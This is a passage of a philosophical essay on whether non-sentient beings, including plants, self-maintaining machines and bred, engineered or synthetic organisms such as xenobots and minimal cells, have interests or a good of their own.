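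Basl saw no evidence that any of these machines was conscious. If we can't tell either way, he argues, we would also have no idea what the machine liked or disliked, and so would have an excuse for treating it wrongly. He gives the example of a woman who buys a car after careful thought. She later hits and kills the president of the United States, who has run into the road, and the death sets off a series of wars. If morality requires producing the best consequences, buying the car was wrong, but nobody would blame her for it. Basl says the excuse lasts only until there is good reason to think that people may be creating a conscious machine and some idea of what its attitudes are.

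Teleo interests are different, because a machine's purpose is usually easy to discover. One of Basl's two reasons for ignoring them is that people mostly use machines for their intended purpose, so the interests of people and machines rarely conflict. He concedes in a footnote that a driver who brakes too hard and too often wears out the brakes while using them as intended.

His other reason is that legitimate psychological interests always take precedence over teleo interests. A woman who doesn't want children may have an operation that stops part of her reproductive system from working. Her wishes conflict with the functions of her organs, and it seems clear that her wishes should prevail. Basl then imagines that biologists could learn something about the origin of plant life by growing a million trees and destroying them, with no bad side effects. He thinks this would be permissible, although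 it would frustrate a huge number of teleo interests for the sake of curiosity. If so, he concludes, people can recycle their computers without worrying about the computers' interests.

The operation proves less than Basl needs. The woman is choosing between two interests of her own, and people may make sacrifices within their own lives that they may not impose on others. Someone may give up sleep to finish a novel, for example, but may not keep her neighbour awake to do so. The million trees are a better test because the trees and the biologists are different beings. But that case shows at most that the trees' interests have little weight. In Goodpaster's terms, it concerns the trees' moral significance and doesn't settle whether they are morally considerable. A person could approve of the experiment and still think that destroying the trees for nothing would be slightly wrong for the trees'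 sake.

Basl considers that possibility and replies that hardly anybody wants to destroy a million trees or computers for no reason. Doing so would be wrong for several other reasons, so it would be hard to tell whether the harm to the trees made it worse. He makes a similar reply about conflicts in which only teleo interests are at stake, as when a parasitic plant attacks its host or a chess program plays against itself. Once a person has to decide whether to intervene, somebody's psychological interests are nearly always involved, and those will settle the matter. These replies support the practical advice, but they don't show that teleo interests count for nothing. Basl admits that he has no further argument for someone who thinks the experiment on the trees is wrong, and says that any thought experiment he offered would beg the question.

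### The 2019 dilemma

In *The Death of the Ethic of Life* (2019), Basl draws a stronger conclusion, which he directs against biocentrism. He first builds the best version of the view he can. It needs a theory of welfare on which a being can be well off without mental states, and he thinks there are good reasons to adopt one. It also needs to explain how a plant can be well or badly off, and he argues that only ends derived from selection can explain this. A biocentrist who rejects that explanation has no account of plant welfare, but one who accepts it must grant that corkscrews and computers have a welfare too. Since biocentrists hold that anything with a welfare counts morally, they would then have to accept that these artifacts count morally too.

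Like artifacts, some groups of organisms would be unwelcome additions, because natural selection sometimes acts on groups and so gives them ends. According to Kent Dunnington's review of the book, Basl thinks this happens rarely with species and never with ecosystems. A biocentrist would therefore have to extend moral concern to a few scattered groups that nobody had thought of protecting, but not to the ones environmentalists care about most.

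Dunnington agrees with Basl that it would be strange to exclude corkscrews because somebody designed them. People usually think purpose is more evident in designed things than in evolved ones. And if design could not give a thing ends, plants designed by God would have none, which a religious biocentrist would not expect.

Basl accepts that the corkscrew has a welfare, so he thinks earlier critics were wrong to stop there and declare biocentrism refuted. He argues instead that there are no grounds for giving moral weight to a plant's welfare but not to the same kind of welfare in an artifact. A biocentrist who still wants to give moral weight to plants must therefore become what he calls a teleocentrist and extend it to everything that is goal-directed. Basl rejects teleocentrism. He holds that plants and artifacts both have a welfare, but that not all welfare matters. He thinks this makes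 little difference to environmental policy, because so much else in nature depends on plants. It might matter in unusual cases, such as deciding whether people owe it to a species to restore it.

Moosavi objects that Basl never explains *why* this welfare doesn't matter. He relies on our reactions to imagined cases in which someone destroys artifacts. She agrees that we owe artifacts nothing, but we would react the same way if they had no interests, so our reactions can't support his view over that simpler one. She finds the reasons he gave in 2014 no better. People sometimes want to use machines against their purpose, and it is unclear why even our weakest whims should outrank a real interest.

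This objection weakens Basl's own position more than it weakens the dilemma. He argues that a corkscrew's welfare doesn't count morally and that a fern's welfare is of the same kind, so it doesn't count either. If the corkscrew has no welfare, our indifference to it gives us no reason to discount the fern's. But this doesn't much help a biocentrist who bases welfare on selection, because the corkscrew has a history of selection too. If it has no welfare, such a history isn't enough to produce welfare, and she needs another reason to think the fern has any.

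### What a biocentrist can answer

Basl lists several ways biocentrists could respond to the comparison between plants and cars. They could deny that the best version of their view gives non-sentient organisms moral considerability, though that would largely abandon biocentrism. They could also deny that welfare depends on goals or that goals depend on selection, or find a new difference between organisms and artifacts. Moosavi answers that functions presuppose something that benefits from them, which is the users in the case of a car and the tree itself in the case of a tree.

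Dunnington adds two more replies that a biocentrist could give. The first is to base the moral standing of plants on something other than their welfare. Regan and Brennan had already explored this possibility for natural objects in general, but it abandons the claim that plants have interests and so leaves Feinberg unanswered. The second, for a religious biocentrist, is to say that a thing has a welfare only if God selected it for some purpose. This would exclude the corkscrew, but the tree would then be rather like the corkscrew, because its purpose would also come from someone else. The biocentrist would have to explain why a purpose that comes from God gives a tree a good of its own if a purpose that comes from a person doesn't give one to a corkscrew.

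Dussault concedes to Sumner that a plant's functions are not a matter of welfare, but proposes that they are a matter of health. He then suggests that being capable of health may be enough to make a thing a candidate for moral concern. This view has the advantage of not implying that a fern can be well off in the way a contented dog is. But if health consists in parts doing what they are for, a car in good working order comes close to being healthy, and Dussault would need a reason to confine health to living things other than how we use the word.

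Basl describes his method as reflective equilibrium, in which one adjusts general principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. This helps explain why careful people have drawn opposite conclusions from the parallel between plants and cars. It is hard to accept all three of these claims: acid is bad for the maple itself, nothing is bad for the car itself, and no relevant difference separates the two. Sentientists reject the first, and Basl and Sandler reject the second. The parallel removes one defence of treating plants and cars differently, which is that plants are goal-directed because their parts have a history of selection. But it gives no reason to conclude that cars have interests rather than that plants lack them.

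A biocentrist can still reject the third claim. Basl and Sandler show convincingly that natural origin is not the relevant difference. Their argument that self-maintenance isn't the difference either is weaker, because it rests on computers, cars and thermostats, which do very little to maintain themselves.

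## Self-maintenance as a replacement for origin

Basl and Sandler thought that only a history of selection could make a part *for* something. Some philosophers of biology hold instead that a heart is for pumping blood because of what it does now for the body. If they are right, a biocentrist may be able to explain why acid is bad for a maple without mentioning the maple's ancestors.

### How a heart keeps itself in existence

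The selection-history account explains why people have hearts, but it does so by pointing to other hearts, which pumped blood long ago in other bodies. Cummins's account describes what a heart contributes now but doesn't explain why the heart is there. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, try to do both with facts about a single living body:

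1. The heart pumps blood.
2. The blood carries oxygen and nutrients to the body's cells and takes away their waste.
3. The cells use what they receive to repair and renew the body's tissues.
4. The heart is made of such tissues, so it will still be there tomorrow partly because it pumped today.

The heart is therefore there because it pumps, which is the pattern Wright was looking for, and this explanation doesn't refer to ancestors. *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions* (Saborido, Mossio and Moreno, 2011) defines a part's function generally as what it contributes to maintaining an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart's thumping is not a function because it doesn't help maintain such an organisation.

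Saborido and colleagues also get a standard of success from the loop. If the heart stops, the body dies and the heart with it, so they conclude that the heart is supposed to pump. A heart that pumps weakly is malfunctioning because the body depends on more blood than it now gets. A vet could judge that a mule's heart is malfunctioning in this way without knowing that mules come from horses and donkeys.

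### Flames, hurricanes, bacteria and robots

Causal loops are common, but few of them seem to involve functions. In Bedau's example, a stick pinned to a rock in a stream creates the backwash that keeps it there. Mossio and colleagues therefore add two conditions. A system has *closure* if its overall pattern and the small processes inside it depend on each other, so that the system needs its own activity, among other things, to keep existing. It has *differentiation* if it also produces distinct structures in different places, each of which contributes something specific to maintaining the whole. The stick seems to fail both conditions, since the backwash only keeps it in place, and it would still exist if it drifted downstream.

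The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced a related idea, autopoiesis, or self-production, in the early 1970s. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that makes the components that carry out those processes, as well as the boundary between itself and its surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together to react.

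| System | Closure | Differentiation | Autopoiesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes: its heat vaporises the wax that feeds it | No: it builds no lasting, separate parts | No |
| Hurricane | Yes: its winds draw in the moist air that drives it | Arguable | No: it builds no boundary |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-repairing robot | In part | Only as far as it makes its own parts | Only if it can make all its essential parts, including its casing |

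The flame also creates an air current that brings in oxygen and carries away the burnt gases. Yet Villalobos and Ward (2015) observe in *Living Systems* that nobody says a flame consumes wax because it is trying to preserve itself.

The hurricane is a harder case than the flame, although philosophers usually mention them together. Warm seawater evaporates, and the vapour rises and condenses, releasing heat that makes the air rise faster and draws in more moist air across the sea. A mature hurricane also has regions that do different things: the wall of cloud around the eye has the strongest updraughts, and the outflow at the top carries away air that would otherwise pile up. If these count as distinct structures that help to keep the storm going, a requirement for differentiated parts doesn't exclude the storm. A cell's parts are far more numerous and depend on one another far more closely,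 but that makes the difference between a hurricane and a bacterium one of degree.

The forgotten copper-mining robot brushes its own solar panels and makes new bearings from scrap. It would break down without this work, so it has something like closure. But if someone switched it off for a year, it would still be there and could start again, whereas a maple whose processes all stopped for a year would be dead. The robot's activity keeps it in working order more than it keeps it in existence. This contrast isn't perfect, since a dry seed can lie almost inert for years and then sprout. The robot falls further short on autopoiesis, because it makes its bearings but not its computer chips. Mossio and colleagues expect their account to cover artifacts eventually, but leave the details for later work.

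### Holm's replacement for Varner's definition

Varner tied a plant's interests to functions that come from natural selection. In 2012, Holm proposed dropping the requirement of natural selection. On Holm's definition, a non-sentient organism has a biological interest in something if and only if that thing contributes to the organism's self-maintenance.

Holm's definition covers organisms that have no ancestors. Holm imagines Arto, a cell that researchers assemble from non-living chemicals. Its membrane lets in only certain substances, and Arto uses some of them to repair the membrane. If the membrane tears, Varner has to say that nothing has gone wrong for Arto, though he might say otherwise of its distant descendants after natural selection had acted on them. By Holm's definition, the tear is already bad for Arto.

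The new definition also works better for McShane's plant, whose pores release too much water for a dry climate. A drying wind does not help maintain the plant, so for Holm, it is not in the plant's interest. Botanists can also usually learn what maintains a plant by studying how it works in its present surroundings, which is easier than reconstructing what helped its ancestors.

Holm regards flames and hurricanes as the main problem. If self-maintenance is enough for having interests, they have interests in the same sense as butterflies. Holm considers requiring differentiation as well, but prefers to accept the result, because explaining purposes scientifically may change our minds about which things have them, and because a flame could have interests that nobody needs to take into account. This makes the conclusion less alarming, but it also makes the account less useful to a biocentrist,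 who wanted to show that the maple's interests count. If the flame's interests can be ignored, she needs to explain how the maple's are different.

Holm took up the same problem again in "Teleology and biocentrism" (2017), as Moosavi reports.

### Which self is maintaining itself?

Spawning does nothing to maintain a Pacific salmon, which dies soon afterwards, so the salmon has no biological interest in spawning by Holm's definition. Some people will welcome this, since it separates the good of an organism from the success of its genes. But the organisational account also has to explain how eggs and sperm can have functions if they don't maintain the animal that makes them. Saborido and colleagues answer that parents and offspring belong to one organisation, which maintains itself across generations. This may be right about functions, but it is awkward for interests, because if spawning maintains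 something larger than the salmon, the interest in spawning would seem to belong to that larger thing.

Hoffmann (2022), who finds the self-maintenance account of interests promising, raises a general form of this difficulty. The account depends on where the boundary of the self lies, and "self" is ambiguous in biology. Anyone who uses the account has to choose a definition of a biological individual and explain why that definition is the one that matters morally. Otherwise, we can't use the account to determine what counts as a harm.

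If self-maintenance gives a being interests, it matters which unit counts as the individual. In an aspen grove, thousands of trunks can grow from one root system. If each trunk is an individual, a forester who fells one has killed something, but if the grove is the individual, she has only pruned it. The question also arises for cells in our own bodies. As a human hand forms, the cells between the fingers die, which separates the fingers. Each of those cells was maintaining itself and producing its own parts, so on a strict reading of the self-maintenance account, their deaths are bad for them, even though they are good for the embryo. A defender might accept this and add that a cell's interests weigh next to nothing. Or she might count only the largest self-maintaining unit, but then she may have to count the grove rather than the tree, or even the biosphere, as Goodpaster was prepared to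 do when he based moral considerability on a definition of life.

### Bruckner on plants and a self-driving car

In *Welfare Subjects and Autopoiesis* (2025), the most direct recent defence of the idea, Donald Bruckner argues that being autopoietic is enough to make something a welfare subject, a thing with a good of its own. He doesn't claim that it is necessary, so he can allow that a sentient being that did not maintain itself would also have a good.

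Bruckner's argument is an inference to the best explanation. People and deer both have a good, and both maintain themselves by seeking some things and avoiding others. Much of this is unconscious. A deer has an interest in its heart speeding up when it runs from a coyote, although it takes no interest in its heart. Bruckner suggests that self-maintenance is what gives people and deer a good, and then looks for it in plants, mostly using examples from Chauncey Maher's *Plant Minds* (2017).

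Bruckner argues that plants distinguish what matters to them from background noise. Bean plants grow thicker stems in windy places, but as far as anyone knows, a tree doesn't respond to the slight shaking caused by a chipmunk running past. A Venus flytrap closes only if something trips two of its triggers within 20 seconds, which saves it from wasting energy on false alarms. When hornworm caterpillars graze on wild tobacco, the plant releases chemicals that attract big-eyed bugs, which eat the caterpillars' eggs and larvae. When kudu browse on acacias, the trees release tannins that are poisonous to the kudu, and neighbouring acacias release them too before anything has bitten them. Bruckner thinks these responses are evidence of what matters to a plant, and that by responding the plant also makes some things matter to it.

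The examples show convincingly that plants do more than thermostats. The last step is harder to accept, because a plant can fail to respond to something that harms it, or respond in a way that harms it. A maple does not respond to a chainsaw until the chain is in the wood, and some poisons kill without triggering any defence. A warm week in February can bring a fruit tree into blossom just before a frost kills the flowers. If a plant's responses determined what was good for it, the poison would not be bad for it and the warm week would be good for it. Holm's definition, which counts whatever contributes to self-maintenance, fits these cases better.

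Bruckner has a separate argument against sentientists, who think that only sentience can give something a good. Most of them would agree that we can harm a person in a coma, or someone born with a neurological disorder so severe that she will never feel anything. To include these people, a sentientist might say that it is enough to have been sentient once, or to belong to a kind that normally is. Bruckner replies that sentience itself then no longer explains why these people can be harmed, and that what they share with everyone else is a body that maintains itself. A sentientist can account for a temporary coma by pointing to the experiences the patient will have after waking. Permanent cases are harder, but a sentientist could say that we protect such people out of respect for who they were, or for their families' sake, and not because anything is still good or bad for them.

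Bruckner accepts that machines could have interests. He imagines Tessler, a self-driving car that isn't sentient. Tessler drives to a charger, warming its battery on the way in cold weather, and plugs itself in. It also changes its own brake fluid from a spare tank and adjusts its tyre pressure to the forecast. When a part wears out, it drives to a service station or calls a tow truck. Bruckner thinks it would still be bad for Tesslers to drive off cliffs if human beings died out and left thousands of them behind.

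Tessler would not count as autopoietic under Maturana and Varela's definition, because it produces hardly any of its own parts. It qualifies only under Bruckner's looser definition, on which an autopoietic thing sustains, maintains and renews itself in response to its surroundings. Depending on others doesn't disqualify it, since people depend on farmers and surgeons. But a maple makes its own leaves from water, air and minerals, while Tessler needs somebody to supply its finished tyres, and the Tesslers would not last long without people to run the service stations. Bruckner denies that an ordinary engine has a good, partly because it can't change its own oil. Tessler is a car with a kind of oil-changer and a few dozen similar devices added, and it is hard to see why adding them should give it a good. A robot that made all its own parts would be a much stronger case.

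Some people find it absurd that we could wrong a houseplant. Bruckner answers that even if something can be good for a thing, that may not always give us a reason to promote it. On many theories, pulling off a robbery is good for the bank robber, but that seems to give nobody a reason to help him. Bruckner adds that if plants and machines do give us reasons, these are extremely weak, and borrows an explanation from Gwen Bradford, who thinks that goods nobody experiences are worth very little. If a woman spends her life trying to build a company worth $10 million, and it reaches that value only after she dies, the achievement is worth far less to her than it would have been in her lifetime. This would explain why someone going on holiday should find a sitter for the dog before worrying about the petunia.

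### Panic disorder

In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) objects that the organisational account implies that too many things have functions, and that three attempts to restrict it have failed. His best-known counterexample, which Moosavi reports, is panic disorder. Someone notices a harmless sensation, such as a fast heartbeat after climbing stairs, and takes it for a sign of disaster. The attack that follows makes her worry about having another, so she watches her body more closely and notices more sensations. She also avoids the place where it happened, so she has fewer chances to learn that nothing terrible happens there. The worry, watchfulness and avoidance each help sustain the disorder in a different way, and the disorder keeps producing them.

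Closure and differentiation both seem to hold. The patient's avoidance of the stairs would then have the function of preserving her panic disorder, although doctors regard the disorder as a malfunction. A biocentrist who based interests on the same two conditions would also have to say that the disorder had an interest in the patient's staying away from her therapist.

She could reply that a disorder is not an organism, but that alone only restates her conclusion. Autopoiesis gives her a better answer, because it requires a system to produce its own parts and boundary. A bacterium does this. Panic disorder doesn't build the brain that does the worrying or feed the legs that walk away from the stairs. The patient's body does both, and would still do so if the patient recovered. The requirement also excludes flames, hurricanes and Tessler. Anyone who wants to base interests on self-maintenance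 would do well to adopt it, even though production is partly a matter of degree, since humans, for example, can't make their own vitamin C.

### Is persisting good for anything?

A better definition of self-maintenance still doesn't show that being maintained is a benefit. Moosavi raises this objection against both the organisational account and theories of selection. The heart's loop shows that pumping helps to explain why the animal still exists, but not that existing is good for the animal, unless we assume so from the start. Moosavi also makes an assumption of this sort by starting from the claim that every function has a beneficiary.

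Saborido and colleagues hold that a flame must behave in a certain way or cease to exist, and they treat this "must" as a norm. But a car must have petrol or stop, and Feinberg was right that this alone doesn't make stopping bad for the car. Nobody chose the flame's condition for it, whereas drivers want cars to run. This makes the condition the flame's own, but it doesn't make it good for the flame. This fits Maturana and Varela's view that living systems have no purposes at all and that purposes appear only in observers' descriptions of them.

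Christine Korsgaard's account of self-maintenance in *Fellow Creatures* (2018) might fill the gap. She distinguishes a functional good from a final good. Something is functionally good for a thing if it helps the thing work well, as sharpening does for a knife. Unlike a knife, an organism that works well keeps itself and its kind going. An animal does this partly by being aware of its surroundings and finding things attractive or frightening. Water looks inviting to a thirsty deer, so the deer goes to it. The deer is now pursuing its own functional good, and Korsgaard thinks this is how final goods come into the world.

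Korsgaard's account explains why survival and health count as successes *for* the deer, which the loop in its heart could not do. But it brings back the requirement of experience, which biocentrists hoped to avoid. An oak that is aware of nothing has a functional good but no final good, so the account helps biocentrists only if oaks have some sort of experience. In *Could All Life Be Sentient?*, Thompson (2022) examines a view of life on which organisms act on what is good or bad for them, and he thinks one can make a plausible case that they all feel it too. But he finds a gap between responding differently to good and bad conditions and feeling them as pleasant or unpleasant. For example, a bean plant thickens its stem in the wind, but this doesn't show that the wind feels pleasant or unpleasant to it.

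A biocentrist can reject Korsgaard's extra condition and insist that self-production is enough, but her only answer to Moosavi is then the judgement that dying is bad for any living thing. On either view, organisms are the typical bearers of interests because of what they do, and a manufactured thing that did the same would have interests too. Holm accepts this about robots, and replies that the difference between organisms and artifacts is empirical. It holds for every artifact so far but might not always hold. Whether the copper robot has interests depends on how much of itself it can make and, if Korsgaard is right, on whether it is aware of anything, but not on where its copper was mined.

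## Bred, engineered and synthetic organisms as test cases

The copper robot is imaginary, but people have been altering organisms for thousands of years and have recently begun to write their genomes. If human design took away a thing's interests, then the more of an organism people had designed, the fewer or weaker its interests should be. A dairy cow would have slightly less of a good of its own than a wild ox, and a bacterium with a synthesised genome would have very little.

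### A cow, a turkey and a mouse

Breeders have made the dairy cow's udder produce far more milk than a calf drinks, but Varner thinks its function is still to feed calves. He defines a part's function as whatever made it adaptive for the animal's ancestors, and cows have udders because calves that drank from them survived. An infected udder is therefore bad for the cow as well as for the farmer who has to throw away the milk.

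Varner thinks the domestic turkey's breast muscle, by contrast, has lost its function. Wild turkeys use it to fly up to their roosts. Breeders enlarged it for meat until, as KQED reports, industrial birds could no longer mate, and all of them now come from artificial insemination. Their bones can't easily carry the weight, and the birds are in constant pain. If the muscle has no function, Varner doesn't have to say that the bird has an interest in growing more of it. The bird still has other interests because its legs and lungs do what they did for its ancestors. The muscle is bad for the bird partly because it overloads those legs and lungs.

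Both verdicts seem right, but they are hard to derive from Varner's definition. Turkeys have breast muscles in the first place because flying helped their ancestors, just as cows have udders because suckling helped theirs. He might say that recent generations matter more, but dairy farmers have also long selected cows for yield, and they usually take the calf away soon after birth. The clearest difference is that the cow could still feed a calf, while the turkey can't get off the ground. This difference lies in what the two parts can do now, and an observer could establish it without knowing who or what had selected them.

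Mice engineered to develop cancer are a harder case for Varner's theory. In the 1980s researchers at Harvard gave mice a gene that makes them very likely to develop the disease, and in 1988 the university obtained a US patent on these "oncomice". Craig DeLancey argued in 2004 that Varner's theory gives the mice an interest in having cancer. Laboratories breed oncomice because they get tumours, so today's mice have the gene because it gave earlier mice cancer. Causing cancer would then be the gene's function, and whatever helped a tumour to grow would be good for the mouse.

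Varner can reply that a technician's choice isn't natural selection, so the gene has no biological function. This fits what he says about the turkey and lets him say that a tumour is simply bad for the mouse, because it damages organs that do have functions. Basl can't give this reply, because he thinks that selection by people also creates functions. He can say that the mouse's interest in avoiding pain comes first, but that implies that curing the mouse would sacrifice some smaller interest of its own, and it is hard to believe that the mouse has such an interest.

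DeLancey's solution, defended in *Ontology and teleofunctions* (2006), is to derive a structure's function from the role it plays in a complex system rather than from its past. The mouse's liver plays such a role in keeping the mouse alive and the tumour does not, whatever the laboratory wanted.

### Genomes copied and cut down

In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute synthesised a bacterial genome of just over a million base pairs, the paired chemical letters of DNA. They transferred it to a cell of a related species, where it replaced the original genome and controlled the cell's growth and division. Holm thinks Preston's prediction that synthetic biology would leave evolution behind overstates the break. The team designed very little of the genome. They copied almost all of it from *Mycoplasma mycoides*, a bacterium that infects goats, and added "watermarks", stretches of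 DNA that identify the genome as synthetic. The rest of the first cell came from an ordinary bacterium. Hardly any of that material remains after a few dozen divisions, but the cell builds its replacements from instructions that evolved in wild bacteria.

In 2016 the J. Craig Venter Institute announced JCVI-syn3.0, a bacterium whose genome it had designed more extensively than its predecessor's, mainly by leaving out genes. It has 473 genes, fewer than any natural organism known to grow by itself in the laboratory. The team did not know what 149 of them did, but kept them because cells without them died or grew too slowly. In *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026) simulate the complete cell cycle of a close relative, JCVI-syn3A. The cell copies its chromosome, enlarges its membrane and divides in about 100 minutes. It does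 this without anyone moving its molecules around, although it needs a rich broth containing many substances it can't make.

Basl and Sandler's imagined minimal organism is therefore close to something that exists, and their argument that starvation would be bad for it applies to the real cell. Varner can accept that starvation would be bad for both of the institute's bacteria. He concedes that an organism with wholly new DNA would have no biological functions, and so no biological interests. But the genes in these bacteria are copies of genes that helped earlier bacteria survive, so he can say they have the same functions they had in the wild.

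### Frog cells in a new shape

A xenobot is a tiny moving body made of frog cells. Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj describe the first xenobots, which a team reported in 2020. A computer program used simulated evolution to find designs that performed a task well. The researchers then shaped stem cells from embryos of the African clawed frog to match those designs, without altering the cells' DNA.

The first xenobots moved using beating heart muscle. In 2021 the team reported others that swam, healed after damage and moved together in groups. Later that year it reported that xenobots could replicate by pushing loose frog cells, which the experimenters had to supply, into piles, some of which developed into new xenobots. Xenobots don't eat. They live for about a week on yolk that their cells carry over from the embryo.

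Gellers and Hoły-Łuczaj argue that something that moves, repairs itself and reproduces has interests worth protecting, even if software designed it. Their argument is less rigorous than the strict standard they set for intelligent machines suggests. When they apply that standard to xenobots, they add that a candidate must have come into existence without human intervention, which no xenobot did. They also think xenobots might not qualify as living things, and they rely partly on Hunt's criterion of being in existence, which the dish holding a xenobot would also meet. They conclude that it is wrong, without a good reason, to stop a xenobot from moving, healing or replicating.

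Healing is the most convincing of these. A xenobot that closes a wound holds together longer than one that doesn't, so healing is plausibly good for it. Swimming is more doubtful. On a frog embryo, tiny beating hairs called cilia sweep mucus across the skin and help protect the embryo. In the later xenobots, cilia drive the body through the water, but not towards food, and a xenobot that lay still might last just as long. We would have the same doubt if we found the xenobot in a pond and didn't know that anyone had made it.

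### New genomes and a cell built from parts

Brian Hie and his colleagues at the Arc Institute and Stanford University used AI to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Woolfson's *A new form of life has just been designed in a lab* dates their announcement to 17 September 2025, and *Science* published the study in August 2026. The team used two genome language models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, which learn patterns from existing DNA and generate new sequences. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers filtered thousands of candidates and assembled 285 of them in bacterial cells. Sixteen produced phages that could reproduce and kill bacteria. In direct competition, some of these outperformed phiX174, a natural phage that infects the same species.

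Woolfson writes that natural selection now has a competitor in life designed by a computer. But these designs still depend heavily on natural selection, because it produced the genomes from which the models learned. This makes the phages hard to classify under Varner's definition, which refers to an organism's ancestors. Unlike the genes in the 2010 bacterium, a new phage gene is not a copy of a natural one, though it may resemble natural genes because the model learned a pattern that selection had preserved. It is unclear whether a model's training data could count as ancestors.

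We can learn less about interests from the phages, because biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive. A phage has no metabolism of its own and can reproduce only inside a bacterium, using the bacterium's machinery. Many biocentrists would doubt that a natural phage has interests, so they have no reason to expect a designed one to have any.

In July 2026 Kate Adamala and Aaron Engelhart's group at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which comes closer to a cell made from scratch. The group put non-living components and a genome of 90,000 base pairs inside a membrane (Eisberg 2026, *SpudCell*). SpudCell feeds, grows, copies its DNA and divides. Other groups had made membranes that divide and had copied DNA inside artificial cells. According to Science News' *No, SpudCells aren't alive*, a biologist outside the project said that nobody had linked the two so that DNA controlled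 growth and division.

Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) reports that SpudCell needs constant deliveries of food and ribosomes (the molecular machines that make proteins), has no defences and gets rid of waste badly. The magazine concludes that it is "not alive by any definition". Youmshajekian (2026), in *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, reports that SpudCells break down after about five generations, possibly because of the ribosomes.

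Suppose the group designs a version of SpudCell that makes its own ribosomes, clears its own waste and keeps dividing as long as it has food. People would have designed more of this cell than of the present one, yet it would have a better claim to a good of its own. Starving it would stop processes it could otherwise have kept going by itself, whereas the present SpudCell will soon fail anyway. If design removed interests, the additional design should have weakened the claim.

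### Holm and Basl on the artificial cell

An improved SpudCell would resemble Arto, Holm's imagined cell. Holm chose Arto instead of the 2010 bacterium because Arto borrows nothing from existing organisms. Its makers haven't programmed it for any task, so it just survives and reproduces in its dish.

Varner accepts the result that a torn membrane isn't bad for Arto, but Holm regards it as a defect in the theory. A yeast cell's membrane does the same job as Arto's, so a biocentrist who thinks a tear harms the yeast should think it harms Arto too.

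Basl agrees that Arto has an interest in a working membrane, but denies that this is a reason to abandon selection history. He counts design as a kind of selection, so he can say that the membrane is for filtering because Arto's designers chose one that filters. He adds that Holm's appeal to self-maintenance can't rule out machines having interests either, because it would be arbitrary to say that self-maintenance matters only in living things. It also implies that hurricanes, which nothing selected, have interests, so Basl thinks biocentrists would concede less by accepting his account.

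Basl's reply works for the membrane because the designers chose it for a function that also keeps Arto alive. But designers can have other aims, as in McShane's example of a car with a button that blows it up. Synthetic biologists sometimes give a bacterium a "kill switch", a set of genes that destroys it if it escapes from the laboratory. On Basl's account, an escaped bacterium would seem to have an interest in its own destruction. Holm's account avoids this conclusion because the switch does nothing to maintain the bacterium.

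In *Is the creation of artificial life morally significant?*, Douglas, Powell and Savulescu (2013) accept that it may be uncertain what functions artificial organisms have, but hold that this is irrelevant to the organisms' moral status. They are clearly right about a synthetic dog that could feel pain, because its suffering would matter whatever its organs were for. Biocentrists can agree about a synthetic bacterium only if they can explain what is good for it without relying on functions.

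### Organisms that serve two sets of purposes

Attfield (2012), in *Biocentrism and artificial life*, extends moral standing to all organisms that come from breeding, genetic engineering or synthetic biology, while noting that biocentrists need not give every creature equal significance. He concedes that genetically engineered organisms behave partly according to their makers' purposes, and that some interests of bred and engineered organisms depend on the interests of other creatures. But he thinks such organisms can still flourish, even if not quite as other members of their kind do, and compares them to cultivated apple trees, which flourish in roughly the way crab apples do.

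The apple tree supports Attfield as the blueberry bush supported Basl and Sandler, but his standard of flourishing is harder to apply to the turkey. He says a creature flourishes by developing the inherited capacities characteristic of its kind, and an enormous breast is now characteristic of industrial turkeys. To say the breast is bad for them, he has to compare them with the kind they came from or appeal to more basic capacities, such as growth and self-maintenance. Only the second would work for Arto, which came from no earlier kind.

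Coyne (2019) gives a more general account of mixed purposes in *The Ethics and Ontology of Synthetic Biology*. Drawing on Aristotle and the philosopher Hans Jonas, Coyne distinguishes purposes that arise in a thing itself from those that come from outside it. All of a machine's purposes come from outside. A car uses petrol without making it part of itself, whereas an organism continually rebuilds itself from what it takes in. A bacterium with a synthetic genome has purposes of both sorts, but so do bred animals.

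Coyne concludes that synthetic organisms differ in kind from natural organisms and machines, but only in degree from genetically modified organisms. This difference in kind probably doesn't affect what can be good or bad for an organism. Bred animals also have mixed purposes, so the same distinction would separate a dairy cow from a wild ox, but nobody thinks a broken leg is bad for them in different ways.

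The cow, the apple tree and the minimal cell are therefore strong evidence that human design does not remove a good that an organism would otherwise have. Neither they nor Basl and Sandler's imagined cell shows that a car has a good, because all the organisms that clearly seem to have interests are alive. The phages and SpudCell don't provide a clear example of a nonliving thing with interests, because the reasons for doubting that they are alive are also reasons for doubting that anything is good for them.

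All of these organisms still owe something to natural selection. The 2010 bacterium has genes copied from a natural bacterium, xenobots consist of ordinary frog cells, and the models that generated the phage genomes were trained on natural ones. Even SpudCell uses ribosomes, which evolved in cells billions of years ago. Someone who thinks that only natural selection gives a thing interests can therefore say that these organisms owe enough to it to have interests. An organism that owed nothing to selection would test that view, but so far one exists only in thought experiments.

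## Identical beings with different histories

The best-known example of an organism without ancestors is Swampman, from a 1987 thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while Davidson is standing nearby. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. Swampman walks out of the swamp, greets Davidson's friends in English and moves into his house, and nobody notices any difference. Davidson thought the two still differed, because Swampman can't recognise friends he has never met. Davidson also didn't see how Swampman could mean anything by his words, since he had never learned them.

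Davidson was writing about thought and meaning, but a duplicate can also test whether interests depend on the past. In 1994 Kaufman used one against philosophers who think that a creature must arise by natural selection to have interests. An organism that arose by spontaneous generation would then have none, and Kaufman called the requirement arbitrary. Basl and Sandler's example is the flower formed by chance, which is better for testing claims about plants because nobody has to settle whether it has a mind. The argument runs as follows:

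1. An ordinary flower has a good of its own.
2. The chance flower is exactly like it in every internal respect.
3. If two things are exactly alike internally, either both have a good of their own or neither does.
4. So the chance flower has a good of its own.
5. The chance flower has no history of selection, so a thing can have a good of its own without one.

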